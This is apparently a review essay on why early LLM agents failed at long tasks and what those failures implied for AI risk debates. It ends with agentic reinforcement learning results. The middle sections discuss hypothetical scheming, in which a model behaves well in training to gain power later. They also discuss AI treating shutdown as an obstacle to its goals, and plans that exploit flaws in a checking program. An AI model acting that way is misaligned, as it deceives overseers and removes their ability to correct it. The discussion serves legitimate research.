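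An agent has more chances to correct its mistakes than a model writing one answer, because a failed command usually returns an error message. But the agents of 2023 often misread these messages or repeated the command that had caused them. According to Chen and colleagues, self-correction does not reliably improve models' reasoning without some outside check. On TravelPlanner, adding external programs that verified the plans raised success well above the 10% that reasoning models reached alone. The reply to LeCun is therefore right in principle, but how much self-correction helps depends on whether the agent receives usable feedback and has learned to use it.

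### Tests in which the plan was supplied

A long task can fail because of a bad plan, missing knowledge or poor execution. Sinha and colleagues designed a test that isolates execution. They gave the model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The test thus provided both the plan, as the sequence of words, and the knowledge, as the dictionary.

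The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. An agent with a constant success rate would need to get only 95.5% of steps right to have a 50% chance of doing so.

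Models looked up numbers or added pairs of them almost perfectly when that was all they had to do, but they made mistakes when they had to keep a running total while looking numbers up. Larger models lasted for many more turns, even though their greater knowledge was of no use in the task.

Accuracy on each turn also fell as a run went on. This could have been due to the growing amount of text or to the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones, or with a chosen share of wrong ones, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the smaller models still lost some accuracy, but models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, stayed close to perfect. As the share of wrong earlier answers rose, accuracy fell in the large models as well.

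The researchers call this self-conditioning. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and after a record full of wrong sums, that may be another wrong sum. Errors in these models were therefore neither independent nor constant in frequency, so (1 − e)^n is too optimistic when e is measured on the first step.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not remove the effect. Telling models to recheck their totals did not remove it either, because some filled their context windows with checks and others made new mistakes while checking.

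Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models more toward correct results than plausible continuations. The setup also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models may have started fresh on each turn. Ordinary models also did better when they saw only the most recent turns, which gives the second explanation some support. Showing only recent turns works here because the last total contains everything the model needs, which is rarely true in real work. The experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

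Reasoning also let models do much more in one turn. The researchers measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even the very large models could not get past six. With reasoning, the limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Taking a majority vote over many answers without reasoning helped only slightly.

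Adding up numbers leaves out most of what makes real tasks difficult, such as choosing between actions. Sinha and colleagues therefore also examined failed runs from more realistic tests, which other researchers had annotated. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% in an online shop and 48% in a simulated household. These shares are rough because deciding whether a run fits the pattern requires judgment. More reasoning does not always help agents either. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*.

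### What models learn by imitation

Research on imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, had described a similar problem years before ChatGPT. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a learner that makes a mistake with probability ε in situations the expert encounters. One of their test cases was a racing game. An expert driver stays near the middle of the road, so a learner that drifts to the edge has few recorded examples of how to get back and may make one mistake after another.

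If each mistake affected only its own step, a model with an error rate of ε per step would get about εT steps wrong in a task of T steps. But if one mistake can spoil every step after it, the number of bad steps can grow in proportion to εT², because an early mistake can spoil most of the task. With an error rate of 0.1% and a task of 100 steps, isolated mistakes would produce an average of 0.1 bad steps, whereas mistakes that spoil the rest of the run would produce about five. Doubling the length of the task doubles the first number and roughly quadruples the second.

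The quadratic figure is a worst case, because an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to errors. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argued that text can be unlike anything in the training data and still be coherent and true. As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the learner act during training and teaching it in the situations that its own behaviour produced.

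In pretraining and the first step of instruction tuning, the model learns by imitating text that people wrote. When it then acts in a loop, it increasingly reads text that it wrote itself. The third step of the InstructGPT method partly applied Ross and Bagnell's remedy, because the model learned from its own replies, but only one reply at a time. This gave it practice in finishing a paragraph it had started, but not in dealing with the effects of its earlier actions, such as a folder it had just disorganized.

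*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) identified another problem with imitation, which is that a model can mistake its own actions for evidence. In repair reports by expert mechanics, the sentence "I replaced the fuel pump" is good evidence that the pump was broken, because the mechanic had examined the car. Now suppose a model has to repair a car whose fault is equally likely to be in the pump or the ignition, and it writes that it will replace the pump without having examined anything. If it reads its own sentence as it would read a mechanic's, and mechanics choose the right part 95% of the time, its confidence that the pump is broken rises from 50% to 95%.

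The model computes P(fault | action), which is correct when someone better informed chose the action. When the model chose the action itself, it should compute P(fault | do(action)), where "do" marks the action as an intervention. This equals the original P(fault), so only what happens afterwards, such as whether the car starts, should change the estimate. Ortega and colleagues call the false beliefs that result from this error "auto-suggestive delusions". They showed that a model can learn the distinction if training treats the model's own actions differently from its observations.

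This analysis fits several failures from 2023. AutoGPT invented facts and then built on them, and agents at ARC Evals pursued a wrong diagnosis of an error. The fit does not prove that this mechanism caused the failures, since an agent could instead have lacked the skill to find the right diagnosis.

### Early answers and unused knowledge

Instruction tuning rewarded replies that looked good on their own, and this may have taught models habits that work badly over several turns. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming and mathematics, and had a simulated user reveal one piece of information per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

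The wording of the pieces explains little of this, because models kept about 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message. In the conversations, the models' best attempts were only around 15% worse than before, but the gap between good and bad attempts more than doubled. Models tended to offer a full solution before they had the necessary information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and stick with that solution when later messages contradicted it.

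A person rating single replies might prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, so the reward is a plausible cause of this habit. Another is next-token prediction, which Albayaydh and colleagues blamed when models in a related test invented missing details of a request instead of asking for them. Reasoning cured self-conditioning in the adding task, but the reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested still got lost in conversations much as the other models did. In those conversations, the early mistake is an assumption about what the user wants.

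Schmied and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied a different weakness, a gap between working out the right action and taking it. Their main test was a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. To do well, it has to try each option often enough to find the best one, even if an early choice has already brought a reward. They tested Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The smallest tended to repeat whichever action appeared most often in its record, regardless of the reward. The larger ones mostly did not do this, but they settled too early on the best option found so far and left others untried.

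The researchers also asked the 27-billion-parameter model to apply a known rule that gives extra credit to options the agent has rarely tried. The model worked through the rule correctly in 87% of cases. When its calculation was correct, it chose the option the rule recommended only 21% of the time and the option with the best payoff so far 58% of the time.

This is a failure of goal-directedness rather than knowledge, since the model would have scored well on a test that asked it to explain the strategy. Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on the model's own reasoning narrowed the gap between what it knew and what it did. However, the model is small, and a bandit problem with a few options is very different from a week-long project.

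### Where newer agents broke down

Most of these experiments examined one mechanism at a time. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened ordinary agent tasks in stages and recorded where and why the agents failed. They named their set of tests HORIZON. The agents used GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, 2025 models well behind the strongest ones of late 2026.

The researchers defined the length of a task as the smallest number of actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent does not make a task longer by clicking the same button fifty times. For websites and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. They lengthened these by adding necessary steps, such as checking file permissions, or by joining several tasks into one. The other two settings were databases and a pair of simulated robot arms.

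Agents succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs. The success rate held up when tasks were extended slightly, then dropped sharply at a different point in each setting. With the robot arms, the GPT agent's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% as the tasks grew, and Claude's fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. If each part of a task had an independent 92.6% chance of success, it would take about 12 parts to bring the rate down to 40.7%, but Wang and colleagues report that minimal extensions were enough.

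This is partly because the robot test, unusually, had the model write its entire plan before the software executed it, so the model could not notice a dropped cube and pick it up again. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to meeting LeCun's assumption that errors are permanent.

A language model classified the 1,995 failed runs by cause. Planning errors, such as a missing step or a wrong order, were the largest category in every setting. They made up 94.9% of failures with the robot arms, 79.3% with databases, 74.9% on websites and 36.7% in operating systems. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of the GPT agent's failures and 2.2% of Claude's, while Claude more often failed to register what had happened in its environment (32.5%). In one operating-system run, an agent saved a list of files to disk with a command that prints nothing. It took the empty screen to mean that there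 were no files and answered zero.

The classifier attributed only 0.1% of failures in operating systems to an accumulation of earlier errors, and none elsewhere. The results on self-conditioning seem to conflict with this because the two studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues labelled their example runs by the immediate cause at the point where the run first went irreversibly wrong, so a bad plan that leads to twenty further mistakes counts as one planning error. Such cases are hard to classify. In one website run, the agent found the total it needed, $365.42, left the page without reporting it, and repeated the same detour until it reached the 60-step limit.

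The percentages are somewhat uncertain. The classifier agreed well with a human expert on 40 runs (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). One chart of the same runs also includes the names of older models, so it is not entirely clear which models produced the runs.

Albayaydh and colleagues describe similar failures in web agents. Agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came after a long history of other interactions, even though the information they needed was still in the context window. The agents mostly lost track of the objective or got stuck in loops. This resembles goal drift, although each task was short.

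### Permanent and removable causes

Of these explanations, only LeCun's predicted that the failures would be permanent, at least for models that write one token after another. That prediction depends on the assumption that errors are not repaired. If an agent can learn to catch most of its errors, the same formula allows very long tasks without any redesign.

The accounts based on imitation implied instead that larger models trained in the old way would improve more slowly than models that practised long tasks. Ross and Bagnell expected a system to improve if it was trained in situations that its own actions had produced. Ortega and colleagues expected improvement from training it to separate what it did from what it observed. If rewards for single replies caused the habit of answering too early, then rewards for whole attempts should weaken it. Sinha and colleagues likewise described their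 results as observations about current models that further training might change.

Wang and colleagues doubted that larger models alone would solve the problem and recommended better planning and memory. Their evidence on size is weak because it comes mainly from two models whose results converged once both were failing most of the time. But their emphasis on planning points to a difficulty for training. Chen and colleagues observe that a single verdict at the end of a task becomes less informative as the task gets longer. After 500 steps, a failing grade does not show which step caused the failure, so training may need a great many attempts to remove a cause that it can remove in principle.

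## What the failures were taken to show about AI risk in 2023 and 2024

The causes of the early failures looked mostly removable, so the poor results of 2023 were a weak guide to what later models would do. Many people took comfort from them all the same. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Chat models that run in a loop with a long-term goal fail to reach it.
2. The systems that theorists fear would reach such goals.
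3. So these chat models are not the systems that theorists fear.
4. No other existing AI system comes closer, so the feared systems do not exist yet.

The logic is sound, and the conclusion was probably true in 2023. Carlsmith's definition requires a system that outperforms the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy, while GPT-4 agents got stuck on tasks as simple as filling in sign-up forms.

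Some people added a fifth step, that the theorists had been wrong to expect such systems at all. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied to people who asked when those who had expected agents would change their minds, given that language models had turned out "not very want-y". The fifth step does not follow from the other four, because every failed run comes from a system that can't do long tasks and so gives no direct information about systems that can. It also needs the premise that whatever kept the models of 2023 from pursuing goals will still be there when models can finish long projects.

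The failures alone were weak evidence about AI risk. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds between two theories by the ratio of its probabilities under each. Suppose someone who expected capable systems to pursue goals of their own would have given GPT-4 a 95% chance of failing at a month-long project, and a sceptic would have said 98%. The failure then multiplies the odds in the sceptic's favour by 98/95, or about 1.03. These numbers are invented, but the two probabilities should be close, because Omohundro and Bostrom were writing about systems far more capable than GPT-4.

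A better argument is that GPT-4 could write essays, explain computer code and propose sensible plans while showing few signs of having goals. This gave people who had expected that much understanding only in systems with goals a reason to revise their view. Ngo had already allowed for the possibility of such understanding without goals in 2020, but much writing on AI risk had not.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) also defends the older theories against this argument. It argues that the harmlessness of language models shows only that they fall outside the class of human-like systems the theories are about. Critics answered that nobody had ever built a system in that class, and asked how anyone could know that future AI would belong to it. Both points are fair. If current models provide little evidence about the feared systems, they can neither refute nor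 support the theories, and the case for expecting such systems has to rest on other evidence or arguments.

### Three readings of a failed run

A failed run can mean that the model lacked the ability, had the ability but did not apply it, or had no stable goal. People who cited the failures often went from claiming a lack of ability to claiming a lack of stable goals without noticing the shift, although the three explanations have different consequences.

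| Reading | What would show it | Example from the tests | What it suggests about later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lacked the ability | The model fails at the hard step even when that step is the whole task | A GPT-4 agent cannot make a convincing copy of a login page | A more skilled model would get further; the failure says nothing about goals |
| It did not apply the ability | The model manages the step when asked separately, but not during the run | A Gemma 2 model works out which option a rule recommends, then picks another | Better training or a better scaffold could help without any new knowledge |
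| It had no stable goal | The model works competently on something other than the task | An agent that should write a program gives advice on writing one | The model is not yet a goal-directed agent, unless training makes its goals more stable |

Only the third reading directly concerns whether a system has goals, and the 2023 tests were poorly suited to detecting what it describes. Even the example in the table is ambiguous, since an agent that gives advice may have kept the goal but reverted to a chat assistant's habits.

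A later study, *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie success at long tasks, and describes simple tests for each. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8. Adaptability and the ability to finish complex work therefore seem to rise together, but stronger models are better at almost everything, which would produce high correlations by itself. A model can also be good at adapting without having any goal beyond the one in its instructions.

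### Models as players of many roles

Some researchers thought it was a mistake to look for a language model's goals. The pseudonymous writer Janus argued this in *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay. Theorists in the 2010s had sorted future AI into agents that pursue goals, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Scott Alexander's *Janus Simulators* explains why Janus thought GPT was none of these.

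Janus called a model that predicts text a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person carrying out a plan and a rock rolling down a hill but have no plan of their own. The model can likewise continue a letter by a saint or a speech by a villain. A character may have goals, but the next prompt can produce a different character with opposite ones. Alexander added that ChatGPT was no more advanced than its predecessors, and that users were only less likely to notice it was a simulator because they nearly always meet the same helpful character.

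Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar view in *Role play with large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They illustrated it with the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I have thought of an object" has normally chosen one. A chat model can produce the same words, answer the questions, and then name a different object each time someone regenerates its last reply. Each object fits the earlier answers, but the model had never settled on one, and Shanahan and colleagues suggested that it had not settled on a single character either.

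This account fits the tests of 2023 well. ChaosGPT, told to destroy humanity, behaved like a villain in a story. The account could also explain self-conditioning, since a run full of errors may read like the record of an incompetent agent.

The simulator account is less reassuring than it sounds. A character that sends emails and runs commands has real effects, whether or not the model behind it wants anything. Shanahan and colleagues themselves noted that a model playing a character that fights for its survival could do as much harm as one with a real survival instinct. A better simulator can also produce more competent characters. The account is most accurate for pretraining. Training that rewards the outcomes of long attempts favours characters that succeed, and *Simulators* appeared before developers did much of this with language models.

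### Whether the older arguments fitted the new training

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, argued that theorists had misjudged how training shapes a system. Byrnes (2023), who was much more pessimistic, reported in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. One of their reasons was that developers can adjust an AI's internal parameters directly, whereas people can influence each other only from outside, with rewards, punishments and words. Belrose said the argument was meant to apply to any AI trained by that kind of direct adjustment, even if it did not resemble a language model.

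In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticised one argument for expecting AI systems to have dangerous goals. According to this argument, a system that wants power later has a reason to behave well during training, whatever it wants the power for. Very many goals would therefore produce good behaviour in training, but people would welcome only a few of them. If training picks more or less at random among the goals that fit, it will probably pick a bad one.

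Their reply was that the same reasoning "proves" that neural networks cannot learn. Take a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of ways to assign answers that agree with all the examples is therefore

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992),

and nearly all of these give wrong answers to the other pairs. Yet networks do learn to generalize from such examples. Training evidently does not pick at random, so the number of bad possibilities tells us little about the chance of getting one.

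Belrose and Pope also rejected the idea that a mind stores its goal separately from the machinery that pursues it. They thought that networks learn many habits, each suited to certain situations, and that a "goal" is a description people give to the resulting behaviour. In one of their examples, a hospital system uses a language model to propose plans for an operation and a second program to pick the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. They argued that, with more plans to choose from, the system would find plans that exploit mistakes in the second program rather than begin to plot against lawyers. One such plan would instruct staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They put the chance that scheming would emerge spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

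Critics of Belrose and Pope accepted that training does not choose evenly among functions but denied that the original argument needed it to. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters than complicated ones do, so counting settings instead of functions favours networks that generalize, though it may still favour unwelcome goals. The dispute then depends on which goals training makes likely, and nobody knows how to calculate that. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) was still examining the same reasoning two years later. Belrose and Pope had refuted the crude version of the argument, but that doesn't show that the danger is absent, and 0.1% is a very confident estimate to base on what remained.

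Their essay also left open how such habits would play out over the long term when a model runs as an agent. Alex Turner, who had written his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning, made that limit more explicit in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024). He thought it implausible that developers would end up with a system that schemes against them just by enlarging networks, pretraining them, and adding a light round of reinforcement learning from human feedback. He said that he was not discussing cases in which developers purposely train an AI to be agentic and autonomous. The first worry he listed was that people would use scaffolds to turn models into agents and then instruct them to carry out large projects.

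In the comments on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a reader asked about reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes over a very long period until a model becomes a general agent. Turner replied that this could be a very bad idea, though it would not obviously lead to disaster: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Another commenter doubted that the training of GPT-4 or Claude 3 was still "light", since it probably included a lot of reinforcement learning on the outcomes of tasks such as programming. If so, Turner's argument covered models that were already becoming outdated when he published it.

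### Competence and wanting

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long concerned with AI risk, thought that the models' failures at long tasks and their lack of goals were more or less the same fact. Nobody can plan a large engineering project completely in advance, because suppliers go bankrupt and parts break. To finish one, a system has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to the same target. Soares calls this behaviour wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

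On this view, a model that is thrown off course by every obstacle will fail at long tasks and also seem to want nothing. As it learns to get past obstacles, it will get better at long tasks and also seem to want things more. Soares wrote that it would be contradictory, or at least extremely surprising, for a model to succeed at long tasks without wanting things more.

He also claimed, with what he admitted was even less argument, that the goal a system pursues may not be the one its developers chose. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans ended up wanting food, warmth and friends, and then invented birth control. If an AI system likewise ends up with a mix of goals that were merely correlated with success in training, an attempt to shut it down becomes another obstacle to those goals.

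Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, disputed the first claim in the discussion of *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. He argued that a system that is very good at answering "Which action would get the most of X?" may answer the same question about Y just as well, in which case it wants neither. A person or a scaffold could complete a project by asking the system the question again after every setback. Critics in the same discussion found the word "want" ambiguous. If wanting means proposing good ways around obstacles to a goal in the prompt, users can change what the system wants by changing the prompt, but the case for danger requires a want that users cannot change.

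Another commenter distinguished the ability to pursue goals from having a goal, since people can work toward an arbitrary aim for a while without devoting their lives to it. Similarly, a simple chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing if its opponent tips over the board.

Defenders of Soares replied that wanting is a matter of degree and that a want set by a prompt is still a want. Whether people can control it is a separate question. This reply defends his first claim by making it close to a definition, so the danger depends on his second claim, which has much less support. A later review of the essay raised the same objection and listed three ways the danger might be avoided. A system might want to act with integrity more than it wants to finish its project. Its wants might take a form that does not lead it to turn against people in new situations. Or developers might decide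 not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own.

The reviewer still thought the first claim contained an important observation. Models do not pursue long-term goals by themselves. People who worry about AI are glad of this, but investors who want an artificial company founder are disappointed and pay engineers to change it.

### Goals that reach beyond the task

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asked when a model might behave well in training in order to gain power later, which he called scheming. He assumed, as in his 2021 report, that the model would be an agentic planner, and treated whether training would produce such models as a separate question. The failures of 2023 bear on that separate question but reveal very little about when such a model might scheme.

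A schemer must meet three conditions. It must understand that it is a model in training and know what the training rewards. It must care about consequences beyond the episode, which is the period over which training pushes the model to improve results. And it must believe that performing well now will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. InstructGPT's episode was a single reply, so even a plan for next week would have extended beyond it, whereas the episode lasts a full year for a model that is rewarded after running a company for a year.

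Training can discourage or encourage goals that extend beyond the training episode. It penalises a model that gives up reward now for a later benefit, and developers can deliberately look for such cases. But a model trained to make a company as much money as possible within a year may simply learn to make money, with no end date. Carlsmith thought that training on long-term goals made goals beyond the episode more likely, and he worried about the commercial incentive for such training. He suggested shorter tasks as one remedy and noted that much AI safety research might not require long ones.

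Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is somewhat better than humans, has coherent goals, understands its situation, and has learned from human feedback on varied, long tasks in the real world. He called this a number from his gut. It is not directly comparable to Belrose and Pope's 0.1%, which is unconditional. The two estimates still conflict, because if only models of this kind scheme, the figures agree only if the chance of such a model is about 0.4%.

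### Whether people would build agents anyway

Developers might deliberately train systems to be agents because agents could be profitable, so dangerous goals need not arise by accident. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, puts economic value first among the reasons people give for expecting goal-directed systems, although her essay lists weaknesses in the overall case for AI risk. Before chat models, some researchers had proposed building only "tool" AI, which gives information and leaves the decisions to people. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive. The essay also argued that agents learn better, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

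Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the other side in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another look for weaknesses and a third estimate the costs, while people choose among the results. Together the services could do almost anything a single agent could, including research that improves AI, and none would need a long-term goal.

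AutoGPT gave some support to both Gwern and Drexler. It appeared about two weeks after GPT-4, so people did turn tools into agents as soon as they could. But it worked by calling a model that answered one prompt at a time, much like one of Drexler's services. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that such a system can have a dangerous goal even if the model inside it has none. If systems that clear their own obstacles do better on harder problems, developers have a reason to let each version make more decisions. Drexler's proposal shows that a safer design is possible, but Gwern had the stronger argument about which design companies would choose.

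### Predictions and later positions

Suppose a capable model has spent a week building an online shop, and the owner tells it to stop and give the stock away. On Christiano's account, the model can plan for the new goal as readily as for the old one. The simulator view also predicts that it will switch, if the character in the text is an obedient assistant. Belrose and Pope would expect the model to do what its training data illustrated. Turner would first ask whether its developers had trained it for autonomy. Soares expected resistance eventually, but mainly from systems much smarter than those people had trained and tested, so a model that complied would not refute him. It would not settle Carlsmith's question either, because a schemer has reason to comply while people are watching.

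One critic of Soares asked for falsifiable predictions and offered one. The critic gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookstore. If that happened, the critic gave an 85% chance that a system as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that nobody had a way to measure how tool-like a system is, and that the disagreement was almost entirely about this.

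Turner changed his mind most clearly, and did so before his 2024 essay. He had written two papers on why optimal decision-makers tend to seek power, which others cited in support of the older theories. By 2024 he thought he had misdirected thousands of hours of work on such theorems. Carlsmith welcomed the essay by Belrose and Pope and agreed that more work might debunk some of the theoretical arguments, but he had always put more hope in experiments. He had commented on their draft that he relied on a looser version of the counting argument, in which scheming deserves substantial weight because a model could come to it in many ways.

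Soares held to his view in 2025, when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical reply, the book's central thesis is that AI trained with methods like the current ones will have preferences very different from human ones and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect. The reply's main objection is that the book offers no theory that data could prove wrong.

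## What training on multi-step tasks changed from late 2024

If the failures of 2023 came partly from rewarding single replies, rewarding whole attempts at a task should have reduced them. Developers turned to such training from late 2024, at about the same time as they started training models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released the first of its models of this second kind, called reasoning models, as o1-preview in September 2024. Many newer models have had both kinds of training, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse.

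### How a model learns from whole attempts

Several studies of agentic reinforcement learning use AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions and about 100 fictional users. The agent receives a request, writes a piece of Python code, reads the result and writes the next piece, often for dozens of turns. Tests then examine the state of the apps. In the version that Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, describe, a round of training has five steps:

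1. The model attempts the same task n times. It picks its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker runs the tests and gives attempt i a reward r_i, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
3. The algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group and computes an advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / (standard deviation).
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that everything the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and everything in the others less so. It skips the text that came from the apps.
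5. The updated model makes a fresh set of attempts.

If two out of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure has one of about −0.58.

The model practises the whole task without being shown a correct solution. Its own actions create the situations it practises in, as Ross and Bagnell had recommended for systems that learn by imitation.

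### Which step deserves the credit

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so when a run of fifty steps fails, the update makes all fifty less likely, even though forty-nine may have been sensible. Only repeated attempts can separate the useful steps from the rest. If reading an app's documentation helps, it will appear more often in successes than in failures, and its upward adjustments will eventually outweigh the downward ones. A useless detour appears in both, so its adjustments roughly cancel out. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists such delayed rewards among the reasons why training over many turns had remained understudied.

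Hard tasks have a further problem. If all n attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task. The chance that a group contains at least one success and one failure is

P = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n,

where p is the model's success rate on that task. At p = 5%, eight attempts give a useful group 34% of the time and 32 attempts 81% of the time. Long tasks push p down quickly. A model that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs a mistake completes a 300-step task about 5% of the time, but a 600-step task only 0.24% of the time. Even 32 attempts would then produce a success in just 7% of groups. This kind of training therefore needs a model that already succeeds now and then, and it works best on tasks of moderate length.

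Partial credit is one way around this. A checker can reward the share of tests passed, so that two failed attempts can still receive different rewards. But partial credit can mislead, since a run that sends the right amount of money to the wrong person might pass most of the tests.

The need for so many attempts also explains why checkable tasks came first. Pu and colleagues ran 90 rounds with 32 attempts at each of 90 tasks, a total of 259,200 attempts. A program can score that many, but a person who needed five minutes for each would take 21,600 hours, and the results of a business strategy might not be known for a year. Training that rewards correct outcomes matured first on mathematics and programming problems with a single answer, where checking is easiest, and then spread to tasks with many turns.

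### The same model before and after

The clearest evidence comes from studies that test the same model before and after the added training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an openly available instruction-tuned model, directly in AppWorld. Their method, LOOP, rewards each attempt by the share of tests it passes and compares that reward with the average for the other attempts at the same task. Pu and colleagues applied their own method, CANOPY, to smaller models.

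| Method and starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AppWorld, normal | 39.2% | 71.3% |
| LOOP, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AppWorld, challenge | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| CANOPY, Qwen3-14B | AppWorld, normal | 32.4% | 83.2% |
| CANOPY, Qwen3-14B | AppWorld, challenge | 19.7% | 66.1% |
| CANOPY, Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-bench Verified | 31.3% | 47.9% |

The challenge set includes apps that are not in the training tasks, so the models had not merely memorised particular apps. The agent trained with LOOP also improved on the kinds of failures seen in 2023. It consulted documentation more often, made fewer unwarranted assumptions, fabricated less information and recovered better from setbacks.

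The LOOP researchers left the hardest tasks out of training because including them made results worse, but Pu and colleagues argue that earlier groups of at most eight attempts had been too small for a model to learn anything from hard tasks. When they retrained their model without the hardest tasks, its score on the normal set fell by 6.0 points, and when they cut the group from 32 attempts to eight, it fell by 16.4. The smaller group also gave the model a quarter as much practice, which accounts for an unknown part of that loss. Switching to partial credit lowered the score by only 1.8 points, and since they ran each variant once, a difference that small may be due to chance.

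Chen and colleagues say researchers have mostly added signals for individual steps because a final verdict reveals so little about a long task. In AppWorld, training on the final verdict alone worked once the model had enough attempts. But an AppWorld task takes dozens of turns, so this result is weak evidence about projects that take thousands.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do. One test is to give the untrained model several tries at each task, count the task as solved if any try succeeds, and compare the result with the trained model's average on single tries. On AppWorld's normal set, the untrained Qwen3-14B solved 58.9% of tasks given four tries, while the trained model averaged 83.2% with one. On SWE-bench Verified the corresponding figures are 43.8% and 47.9%, so greater consistency could account for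 up to three quarters of the gain there. The untrained models would also have solved more tasks with a hundred tries than with four. Agentic training seems to help a model apply abilities it already has, and in AppWorld it probably also helps the model acquire new ones.

### Training that collapses

These gains are not automatic. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models, most with half a billion parameters, on four tasks: a choice between two gambles, Sokoban (a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes and cannot undo a bad push), a walk across slippery ice, and an online shop. Runs lasted at most five turns.

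With standard algorithms, scores in the gambling task and Sokoban rose at first and then collapsed. Early in training the models reasoned about the gambles in varied ways, but later they repeated the same phrases whatever the situation. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap". The model learns from its own attempts, so a phrase that happened to precede a reward appears in more attempts and is then rewarded more often.

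The model's attempts at the same task became alike before its scores fell. In one run on the ice task, the spread of rewards among those attempts dropped sharply at round 40, while the average reward held until round 90. So the researchers trained only on the tasks whose outcomes varied most from attempt to attempt. Keeping the most variable 75% extended stable training from 100 rounds to 140, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse.

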